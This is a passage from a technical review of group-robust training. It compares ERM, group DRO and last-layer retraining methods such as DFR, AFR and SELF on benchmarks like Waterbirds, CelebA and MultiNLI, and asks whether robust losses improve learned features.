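| Balanced features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Balanced classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, nearly all of the benefit comes from how the classifier is trained. Yang and colleagues found that when they held the classifier's training fixed, no method of training the features gave a notable gain. This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found for rare classes and what Izmailov and colleagues found for spurious features.

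Under attribute imbalance the result is reversed, and only the features seem to matter. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts, explicitly disagreeing with Izmailov and colleagues and with Rosenfeld and colleagues. With unseen attributes, balancing either stage slightly lowered accuracy, which is unsurprising because no weighting can make up for examples missing from the training data.

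The disagreement therefore depends on a gain of 1.1 points, which Yang and colleagues report without an error bar. In their main benchmark, ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs. Averaging over datasets reduces this noise, but probably not enough to make a one-point gain convincing.

### Groups or classes

The table from Yang and colleagues probably shows the effect of balancing classes rather than groups. They describe drawing balanced samples from each group, or from each class if attribute labels are not available. They state that their results come from runs without attribute labels unless they specify otherwise, and they don't specify otherwise for this experiment.

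The size of the gains supports the same conclusion. The main benchmark includes classifier retraining (CRT), a method from Kang and colleagues that keeps ERM's features and retrains the classifier on balanced samples. Without attribute labels, CRT beat ERM by 7.2 points on Waterbirds, 12.0 on CelebA and 1.0 on MetaShift, an average of 6.7, which is fairly close to the 8.1 in the table. With attribute labels, CRT gained 10.6 points on Waterbirds and 24.6 on CelebA, so the average would be much larger.

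If the experiments balanced classes, the column for attribute imbalance means very little. MultiNLI's three classes are already equally common to within a tenth of a percentage point, so class balancing changes almost nothing. A balanced classifier could hardly help there, and any gain from "balanced" features would have to be noise. The only other dataset whose sole shift is attribute imbalance is MIMIC-CXR, which contains chest X-rays. Its classes are in a ratio of about 60 to 40, and balancing them does not even out its attributes, which are race and gender.

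Kirichenko et al. and Nguyen et al. raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by using group labels to train a new last layer on ERM's features. On this dataset at least, the lack of improvement from a balanced classifier seems to come from the choice of what to balance rather than a defect in the features.

The −0.3 for spurious correlations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Giving waterbirds more weight as a class still leaves 95% of them on water, so it hardly tests whether group weights would improve a bird detector. Even if Yang and colleagues did balance groups, they used resampling or fixed weights, not group DRO.

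### Group DRO in the main benchmark

In their main benchmark, Yang and colleagues compare complete networks from 20 methods, including group DRO. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset and repeated the best one three times. Without attribute labels, group DRO treats each class as a group and DFR balances only the classes. Averaged over the twelve datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO, 66.1% for CRT and 66.2% for DFR.

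Single datasets account for much of these differences. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with classes in a ratio of about 9 to 1, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. This 33-point increase makes up 60% of its total gain over ERM. On the other eleven datasets, it gained an average of 2.0 points.

DFR's lead over group DRO comes mostly from Waterbirds, where DFR reached 89.0% and group DRO 73.1%. DFR had an advantage there unrelated to features, because it refits on data from the validation set. Each kind of bird is spread evenly over both backgrounds in that set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Without this advantage, CRT reached only 76.3%.

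With attribute labels, group DRO and DFR both improve a great deal. The table gives worst-group accuracy without and then with labels:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 69.1 | 73.1 → 78.6 | 89.0 → 91.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 → 62.6 | 68.3 → 89.0 | 73.7 → 90.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 → 63.7 | 61.5 → 70.6 | 64.4 → 69.6 |

ERM improves slightly with group labels because, in those runs, Yang and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Selecting on the test set makes all the figures on the right somewhat optimistic. On CelebA, group labels add about 21 points to group DRO and 17 to DFR, far more than the difference between the two methods. DFR, which uses ordinary features, finishes ahead of group DRO on two of the datasets and one point behind on the third.

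Group DRO scores 64.1% on MultiNLI without attribute labels and 76.0% with them. So Yang and colleagues' finding that existing methods barely help with attribute imbalance depends partly on withholding those labels.

Better features from pretraining do produce a large gain on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared vision transformers of the same size pretrained on different data. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. DFR, which refits the classifier, reached 80.4% and 87.5%, respectively. This seven-point difference is several times the largest effect of balancing the features in the nine-way experiment.

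### Why refitting helps

A refit score is useful for comparing features only if it is clear what refitting does. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had put this in doubt in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, where they found that refitting could be surprisingly effective even when group labels were used only to choose the model. Perhaps a new last layer was less biased for some reason unrelated to balance.

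Hill and colleagues first tried to explain the result by neural collapse, a phenomenon in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same features. Their hypothesis had three steps:

1. During ERM training, the features of each class collapse to the class average, which the majority group dominates, and the original last layer fits these averages.
2. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network has never trained on them.
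3. A new last layer fitted on held-out examples therefore moves toward the maximum-margin boundary, which may treat the minority groups better.

Hill and colleagues found evidence against neural collapse. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the distance between class averages. This ratio falls to zero under neural collapse. On all four standard benchmarks, it dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. The values for training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other.

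The margins did not explain the result either, because the smallest margin in a group was only loosely related to the group's test accuracy. The correlations were between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments and no higher than 0.53 on any dataset. The new last layer also had not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. Thus, even a single linear layer stays far in practice from the limit described by the theory of reweighted losses.

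### Setting the group ratio in each stage

Hill and colleagues' second hypothesis was that refitting helps because the new data are better balanced. To test it, they controlled the group ratio, the size of a class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group. They used ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and set them independently for the ERM training data and the refitting data. The lowest ratio is close to the natural one in Waterbirds, and a ratio of 1 in the refitting data corresponds to DFR.

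They discarded examples to reach each ratio, kept the classes equal in size, and held the total amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they trained ERM networks on the data from both stages together, combining the 80% of images that a refit network used for the features with the 20% it used for the last layer.

Refitting clearly helped only when its data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. A network refit at a given ratio also had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained at that ratio from the start, with the closest match on CivilComments. This is fairly direct evidence that balanced data does not improve the features much. If it did, networks that used balanced data in both stages should have done clearly better than those that used it only in the refit.

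Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the worst-group accuracy of the refit networks and that of the ERM networks:

| Group ratio in refitting | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

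They take the average correlations, which exceed 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, as support for their hypothesis. But these correlations are separate from the finding of similar accuracy at equal ratios, and they may even count slightly against the view that only the last layer matters. There is one coefficient for each refitting ratio, so each apparently compares the two kinds of network across the five training ratios. A high value would then mean that better balanced training data still raise accuracy after an identical refit, which would be an effect on the features.

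A correlation does not measure how large that effect is, because refit accuracy can correlate equally well with ERM's accuracy whether it rises by one point or thirty. The close match at equal ratios suggests that the rise is small, at least on CivilComments.

Even a substantial rise would not show that group DRO improves features, because raising the ratio from 0.05 to 1 with the total held constant gives the network about ten times as many different minority images, while group DRO adds no new images. The design also forces the datasets to be small. A balanced Waterbirds training set can contain at most 224 images, four times the size of its smallest group, and holding the total constant applies the same limit to every other ratio. Features learned from so few images probably stay close to the pretrained ones, which would hide differences that appear with more data.

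### Good last layers on badly trained features

In another experiment, Hill and colleagues kept the benchmarks in their usual proportions. They trained ERM networks in four ways: with no class balancing, with examples discarded from the larger classes, with the smaller classes sampled more often, and with larger loss weights on the smaller classes. They then refit each network's last layer in the same four ways, giving 16 combinations per dataset.

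On CelebA, ERM with larger loss weights for the rare class had very poor worst-group accuracy. After a class-balanced refit of the last layer, however, the same features matched the best class-balanced ERM network to within one standard deviation. The original training had evidently damaged the last layer much more than the features. Izmailov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained too long with group DRO.

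There were exceptions in both directions. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, ERM did better than every refit version. In three combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, the refit network beat all the ERM networks by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suspect that the particular examples used for refitting caused the improvement in those cases.

They also trained whole networks with balanced groups instead of balanced classes. They did not test group DRO itself, and the closest method they tested was fixed group weights. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training, whether they gave small groups larger loss weights or sampled them more often. On MultiNLI, it dropped with larger loss weights. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size avoided this drop.

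The balancing method also mattered in the refit. On CelebA, discarding examples to make the groups equal consistently beat weighting the groups or sampling the smaller ones more often, regardless of how the classes had been balanced when training the features. Hill and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, and got matching results.

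## What refitting the last layer measures and what it misses

Nearly all the evidence that group DRO does not improve the features comes from refit scores. A refit score is the worst-group accuracy of a new last layer, fitted to a frozen representation by one particular procedure on a limited set of balanced examples. Izmailov and colleagues use it to measure how well a linear classifier can decode the core feature from the representation, but different representations can get the same score.

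In the two-feature model, for example, a balanced refit gives the background feature zero weight and reaches 84%, the same as a network that had deleted the background from its representation. So if group DRO removed spurious features without improving the core feature, refit scores would not show it.

### Limited data and the choice of fitting method

DFR refits the last layer on small balanced samples. One draw contains 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA, where the classifier has 2,048 input features. It contains 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI and 8,444 comments on CivilComments, where the classifier has 768. The score therefore depends both on whether the representation contains the core feature and on how easily a classifier can find it among the others with a sample of that size.

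Accuracy after refitting is also not an upper bound on what the features support. On CivilComments, refitting lowered the accuracy of early-stopped group DRO by 3.1 points and that of early-stopped class reweighting from 78.9% to 76.9%. The original last layers may have been better because they had learned from about 269,000 comments, more than 30 times as many as one balanced draw. Equal group sizes are also not always best for a refit, although Hill and colleagues note that they usually come close.

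Scoring each network by the better of its two last layers, original or refit, corrects for this and raises group DRO's average lead over ERM on the five datasets from 0.1 points to 0.9. Group DRO trails by 0.4 points on Waterbirds and leads by 0.9 to 1.7 on the other four. This calculation slightly favors group DRO, because its two last layers often perform so similarly that choosing the better one on test data partly reflects chance. Even so, 0.9 points is about 5% of the 19.1-point lead group DRO had before refitting.

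The analysis by Stromberg and colleagues shows how much the fitting method can matter. In one example, two classes have normally distributed features whose averages are four standard deviations apart, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, and there are five examples per feature. With unlimited data, a linear classifier would misclassify 2.3% of each class. With the limited data, according to their formulas, the error is 5.5% using the best loss weights and 9.1% after discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size. The features are identical in all three cases. DFR also discards examples, though averaging over ten draws should recover some of the lost accuracy.

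The scale of the features also matters. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight. If the features vary a lot in some direction, a small weight is enough to change the score, so using that direction adds little to the penalty. For example, if the background direction has a standard deviation of 5 and the bird direction has one of 1, producing the same spread in the score from the bird direction adds 25 times as much to the penalty. Whitening removes this preference for high-variance directions by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

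On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced linear classifier by 13.5 points compared with untouched features and by 23.6 points compared with standardized ones. Standardization, the usual preprocessing in DFR, does worse than whitening because it rescales each feature separately, which leaves the features correlated. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI.

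These effects are much larger than any difference between ERM and group DRO after refitting. The choice of data matters about as much, since refitting on images the network has already trained on can lower accuracy by more than 14 points. However, Izmailov and colleagues refit all their networks in the same way, so the method could hide an advantage of group DRO only if it suited ERM's features better. Feature scale would probably favor group DRO instead. If group DRO shrank the background direction, an ordinary refit would separate the bird classes more easily, and group DRO would look better than it does after whitening.

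### Benchmarks with little to learn

On FMOW, the refit could have hidden only a small advantage for group DRO. Before refitting, when both last layers had learned only from older images, group DRO led ERM by just 1.7 points. If its features held up better over time, refitting on newer photographs could hide that advantage, because the new last layer would adjust for the drift in ERM's features. The refit is also a rough measure here, with about 56 balanced images for each of the 62 classes.

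On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and refit its last layer without training the feature extractor on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the features with ERM first raised this only to 92.9% in one comparison and 91.1% in another. Group DRO started from the same pretrained features, and its final checkpoint also scored 88.2% after refitting.

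Better features can still raise the Waterbirds score, but they come mostly from better pretraining. ConvNext Large, a newer image network, reached 94.0% after pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection that includes many of the same bird types. Also training the network on Waterbirds raised its score to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning. The near tie between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about how the two losses would compare on a dataset that required the network to learn more.

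Training matters somewhat more on CelebA, where the best networks reached 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it. It matters most on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy there when a new last layer predicts either the relation between the sentences or the presence of a negation word, before and after ERM training:

| New last layer predicts | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
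|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, before training | 37.4 | 34.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Relation, after training | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Negation, before training | 69.9 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 |
| Negation, after training | 83.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 |

On MultiNLI, BERT-Base starts close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels and gains 36 points. MultiNLI would therefore be a good place to see whether group DRO helps a network learn better features, but group DRO led by only 0.7 points after refitting. This result is more informative than the one on Waterbirds, even though the group DRO figure has no error bar.

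### Features that mix the core and the shortcut

A high refit score also does not prove that the new last layer uses only the core feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, show a colored patch stuck to the skin. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

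| Group | ERM | Last layer refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that was worst under ERM. After the refit, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so by the usual definition the rise is from 64.4% to 77.7%.

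They then examined which image regions activate individual features. Some features responded only to the patch, and DFR dropped at least some of these by giving them a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third type responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and DFR kept some of these. Overall, DFR dropped 96% of features on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds.

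A linear classifier can sometimes separate the signals in a mixed feature. If one feature responds to the lesion plus the patch and another to the patch alone, the classifier can subtract the second from the first. Subtraction cannot recover the lesion signal from a feature that stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Le and colleagues give examples but do not count the mixed features, and they acknowledge that their activation maps may be inaccurate. The accuracies also raise doubts about the pasted patches. If the ERM network associated patches with benign lesions, pasting them onto malignant images should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy was almost the same on malignant images with and without patches. After refitting, accuracy was higher on images with patches in both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from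 real ones, so the new last layer could use the difference to recognize malignant images. DFR would then be relying on the patches, but through a new shortcut created by the dataset.

A more direct way to measure mixing is to separate the object from its surroundings with a mask and score each feature's response to both. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Le et al., 2023) uses bird masks to score the features of three pretrained networks on Waterbirds. Applying such a score to ERM and group DRO networks would show whether group DRO separates the bird from the background any better, but Le and colleagues studied only ERM features.

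### Whether the spurious feature stays readable

Izmailov and colleagues also refit the last layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label. On Waterbirds, ERM features predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Training on Waterbirds or FMOW did not consistently make the spurious feature easier or harder to predict from the network's features. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict during training in many networks, although ERM does nothing to discourage its use. Even so, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) finds that people who share an attribute such as a beard still lie close together in the features of a trained CelebA network.

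The table above shows that training on MultiNLI made both negation and the sentence relation easier to read from the representation. The two can also change separately. When Izmailov and colleagues raised BERT-Base's weight decay from 0 to 1, the refit score for the relation barely moved, from 73.8% to 74.6%, while the score for negation rose from 83.6% to 90.1%. The two networks score nearly the same in the usual comparison, even though they differ by 6.5 points on negation, the spurious feature.

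Robust training can make a shortcut easier to detect from a network's features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods that use a weak model to identify examples a shortcut can solve and reduce their influence on the main network. One shortcut was word overlap. When every word of the second sentence in a pair also appears in the first, the pair is often labeled as entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. One of the methods raised accuracy on test pairs where this rule fails from 38.9% to 75.3%, while the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to detect the overlap from the features rose from 88.8% to 93.6%.

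They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which introduced this measure for probing, found it more informative and stable than accuracy alone. Description length is shorter when a classifier can learn to predict the labels from few examples. For word overlap, it fell from about 0.31 bits per label in the ordinary network to 0.21 in the robust one, so the shortcut was easier to extract from the more robust network.

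*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a reason for this. Some spurious features, such as a director's name in a film review, have no bearing on the label. Others, such as negation, are necessary for determining the label but not sufficient. Removing "not" from "the differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else, so even a perfect reader has to notice it. The paper reports that deleting such features from a representation considerably reduced accuracy. On MultiNLI, then, a good representation should make negation easy to read, and the last layer has to combine it properly with the rest of the sentence. In bird classification, by contrast, the classifier never needs the background.

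Mendelson and Belinkov did not test group DRO, so their finding does not show that group DRO strengthens spurious features.

### More direct comparisons of group DRO and ERM

Some comparisons use edited images to see what a classifier responds to. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), edits that changed a Waterbirds classifier's prediction also changed the output of a separate background classifier. The relative change in that output was 0.35 for edits targeting the baseline network and 0.25 for edits targeting a group DRO network. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) reports a similar contrast on medical images, where edits for the ERM classifier altered the spurious mark and edits for the robust classifier altered the diseased area. Both tests use the original last layer, so the difference could come entirely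 from that layer.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, instead froze the features of ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA and tested them in several ways. They also trained group DRO with an added penalty that pulls the average features of men and women with the same hair color together. The figures are averages over three runs and give worst-group accuracy, except for the row on gender, which gives ordinary accuracy:

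| Test | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 43.9 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| New last layer, balanced data | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| New last layer, ordinary training data | 40.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 |
| Predicting gender from the features | 93.2 | 92.5 | 72.2 |
| Whole network after 30 more epochs of ERM | 40.9 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| New last layer for smiling, ordinary training data | 74.2 | 74.0 | 79.6 |

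The last column shows that comparing only balanced refits can miss a large difference. With balanced data, the penalty appears to add 3.1 points to group DRO, well within the variation between runs. With the ordinary, biased training data, it adds 23.4 points, because gender is harder to read from the features learned with the penalty and a new last layer relies on it less.

Group DRO without the penalty shows no such difference from ERM. It leads by 42 points with its original last layer, but the two are within two points on every other test in the table. Its features predict gender almost as well as ERM's, and a new last layer trained on biased data does just as badly on its features as on ERM's. Training it for thirty more epochs with ERM removes nearly all of its advantage. This is the strongest evidence so far that the two representations are similar in more than their refit scores,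 at least on CelebA.

Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO led ERM by 1.7 points on CelebA. With the balanced refit used here, group DRO trails ERM by 2.0 points, with standard deviations of 2.9 for ERM and 2.2 for group DRO. This does not overturn the earlier result, because the networks here are smaller and the refit differs, but it makes a general advantage on CelebA less likely.

There are small signs that group DRO changes the representation. Deng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict twelve facial attributes from each method's frozen features, and group DRO came within one point of ERM on all of them. Its largest deficits were for heavy makeup (1.0 points) and lipstick (0.8), the two attributes most closely tied to gender, and for gender itself (0.7). The gender result had a standard deviation of only 0.1 for each method, so group DRO probably weakens gender information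 slightly.

Their results were less consistent for the distance between the average features of the two genders within each hair color. With ResNet-18, this distance was lower for group DRO than for ERM (0.074 against 0.090), but with ResNet-50 it was about the same (0.019 against 0.018). Multiplying all the features by a constant also changes the distance, so a small difference may reflect only their scale. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a related measure of how poorly representations align within a class rose as the spurious correlation in the training data grew stronger and worst-group accuracy fell. Those results are for ERM networks, so they do not show what group DRO does.

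Testing transfer to new conditions could also reveal a hidden difference. On CelebA, new last layers trained to detect smiling gave nearly equal results, but group DRO led by 0.2 to 2.0 points on the unseen domains that Ye and colleagues tested. Both results could hold, because smiling is a new task on familiar kinds of photographs, whereas the unseen domains include changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches.

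No published study appears to measure how the refit accuracy of ERM and group DRO changes with the number of refitting examples. Suppose both methods reached 90% accuracy when refit on 10,000 examples, but group DRO needed only 100 examples to reach that accuracy and ERM needed 1,000. Group DRO's features would be more useful to anyone with little balanced data, even though a single large refit would show a tie. Description length would summarize this difference in one number if researchers applied it to the core feature.

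It also seems that no one has directly measured how similar the two representations are, for example with centered kernel alignment, which compares the patterns of similarity among examples in two networks. A low value would show that group DRO had reorganized the features, but not whether it had improved them.

A nonlinear classifier could use information that a linear refit cannot. If the label were the exclusive or of two yes-or-no features in the representation, a linear last layer could get at most three of the four feature combinations right, while a small nonlinear network could get all four. But a flexible classifier with enough data can also learn the task from mediocre features. A fair comparison would need to train the same nonlinear classifier on the same limited data, using features from ERM, group DRO and the original pretrained model.

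## What robust losses are still good for

If group DRO's advantage lies mostly in the last layer, training a whole network with it seems to take more compute than necessary to get that layer right. Refitting one linear layer takes minutes and works on a network someone else has already trained. But the two methods differ in the group labels, tuning and data they need, and those differences sometimes favor group DRO.

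### Balancing the groups in ordinary training

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two simpler ways of training the whole network. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Group resampling keeps all the examples but draws each group equally often. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

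| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group resampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

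ERM does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in most comparisons, because they tuned it for worst-group accuracy too. Group DRO leads it by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, which did not tune ERM this way, the gaps were 21.8 and 46.6 points. Much of the apparent benefit of a robust loss may therefore come from using group labels to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training.

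Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude a correction for MultiNLI, where the shortcut is mild because few pairs contain a negation word. Removing the shortcut by subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. Group DRO can instead adjust the extra weight on rare groups according to their losses. Nguyen and colleagues also found group DRO well ahead on MultiNLI when they trained only the last layer on frozen ERM features. Group DRO's lead thus probably comes from how it weights the examples, and doesn't require training the whole network.

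### Labels, tuning and computing time

Group labels are most valuable in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 17.2 for group resampling and 10.4 for group subsampling. Group labels in the training set helped much less. Drawing classes equally often, which needs no group labels in training, gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, 2.2 points below drawing groups equally often.

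Group DRO also depends heavily on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and group resampling lost 12.0, but subsampling lost only 1.5. The theory of reweighted losses would predict this.

An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took a median of 39 minutes with group DRO and 5 minutes with subsampling. Subsampling's advantage is smaller than this on small datasets, because each of its epochs contains fewer examples and the network may need more epochs. On CelebA, subsampling reached its best checkpoint after about 45,000 images and group DRO after about 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, however, subsampling needed 175 passes through its 224 images, or about 39,000 images, compared with 29,000 for group DRO.

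Tuning probably takes more compute than any of this, because group DRO requires training the network again for every new combination of settings. Refitting can reuse one trained feature extractor for all of its settings.

### Refitting with fewer group labels

DFR still needs group labels to build its balanced sample. LaBonte and colleagues tried balancing only the classes in the refit, which needs no group labels. With half of the validation set as refitting data, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.0% for their version of DFR, 80.4% compared with 81.8% on CivilComments, and 64.7% compared with 70.8% on MultiNLI. Class balancing therefore nearly matched DFR on CivilComments, but not on the other two datasets. The result was about the same whether or not they had balanced the classes while training the features.

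They then considered the case of a single training set and no extra data. They trained on most of the set with balanced classes and used the remainder, 5% in the main experiment, for a class-balanced refit. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. The refit figures are the best of four splits, so they are slightly inflated.

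LaBonte and colleagues call this a "free lunch" and don't settle why it happens. On CivilComments, the refit may mainly replace early stopping, since Izmailov and colleagues' early-stopped network with class reweighting reached 78.9% without a refit. That would also fit Hill and colleagues' finding that poor class balancing can damage the last layer much more than the features.

LaBonte and colleagues developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to close the remaining gap to DFR. The method is designed to find minority examples without using group labels. Its most successful version works as follows.

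1. Train a network with ERM and keep an early checkpoint, saved after 10%, 20% or 50% of training.
2. Run the early and final networks on held-out examples, which need no labels yet, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Select the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest disagreement and ask for their class labels.
4. Starting from the ERM last layer, continue training that layer alone on the selected examples, with balanced classes.
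5. Choose the checkpoint, the number of examples and the learning rate by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data with group labels.

Disagreement between the two networks should point to minority examples. Suppose both networks have the same core feature c and spurious feature s, but the final one has moved weight δ from s to c. Its score then differs by δ · (c − s), which is zero for a majority example with c = 1 and s = 1, and 2δ for a minority example with c = 1 and s = −1. If training moves weight toward the shortcut instead, the scores differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the method does not depend on which network is more biased.

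SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, close to DFR except on CelebA. Selecting examples by disagreement explains only part of this, because choosing them at random gave 91.1%, 80.2%, 80.5% and 65.0% on the same datasets. Disagreement helped most on MultiNLI and not at all on CivilComments.

Another version of SELF selects the examples that the ERM network gets most wrong. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, the last layer still misclassified nearly all of them after finetuning. LaBonte and colleagues go too far in concluding that it could not fit them with the features fixed, which would be evidence that ERM's features are inadequate. BERT has 768 features and the method selects at most 500 examples, so some linear layer can almost certainly fit them all, but the short finetuning didn't reach it.

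### Weighting examples by their errors

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which keeps every held-out example but gives more weight to those the ERM network predicts poorly.

1. Split the training set at random, with 80% for the features and 20% for the last layer.
2. Train the network on the larger part with ERM until it converges.
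3. For each example i in the smaller part, record p̂ᵢ, the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
4. Compute fixed weights from these probabilities:

μᵢ = β_{yᵢ} · exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_{yⱼ} · exp(−γ · p̂ⱼ)

5. Freeze the features and find the last layer φ that minimizes

Σᵢ μᵢ · ℓᵢ(φ) + λ · ‖φ − φ̂‖²

Here β_y is one divided by the number of examples in class y, which balances the classes, and φ̂ is the original last layer. γ determines how strongly errors count, and λ keeps the new last layer near the original. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of one from the same class with p̂ = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this value gives each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the images range from 1% to 73%.

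AFR adds about 6% to ERM training time. It needs group labels only to choose γ and λ, and very few are enough. With five labeled validation images on Waterbirds, AFR achieved almost its full improvement, while DFR overfitted the same five images and did worse than ERM.

AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds but only 82.0% on CelebA, about six points below DFR. The ERM network often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, and there are far more of the women, so they get most of the extra weight. A refit on the same data with weights that balanced the groups exactly reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find better weights from the class labels and the ERM predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. On CelebA, errors alone evidently do not contain enough information to identify the minority.

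### Weighting examples by their influence

A third kind of refit uses a few group labels to decide how much weight to give each of the other examples. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this with GSR, the method they present in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. They need group labels on the validation set, and they use half of that set to guide the weights and the other half to select the final model.

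1. Hold out 10% of the training set and train the network on the rest with ERM.
2. Give the held-out examples equal weights and fit a new last layer to them, with an L2 penalty.
3. Measure each group's loss L_g on the guiding half of the validation set, and multiply that group's importance by exp(L_g/τ), where τ is a constant. Then rescale the importances to add up to one.
4. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-out example i would change each group's loss.
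5. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the losses of the important groups, and lower the others, to zero if necessary.
6. Refit the last layer with the new weights and repeat steps 3 to 5, for 50 to 100 rounds in all. Keep the last layer with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set.

Step 3 is the same exponential rule that group DRO uses, so the robust objective survives, but it now acts only on the last layer. The estimate in step 4 is called an influence function:

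influence of i on g = −∇L_gᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

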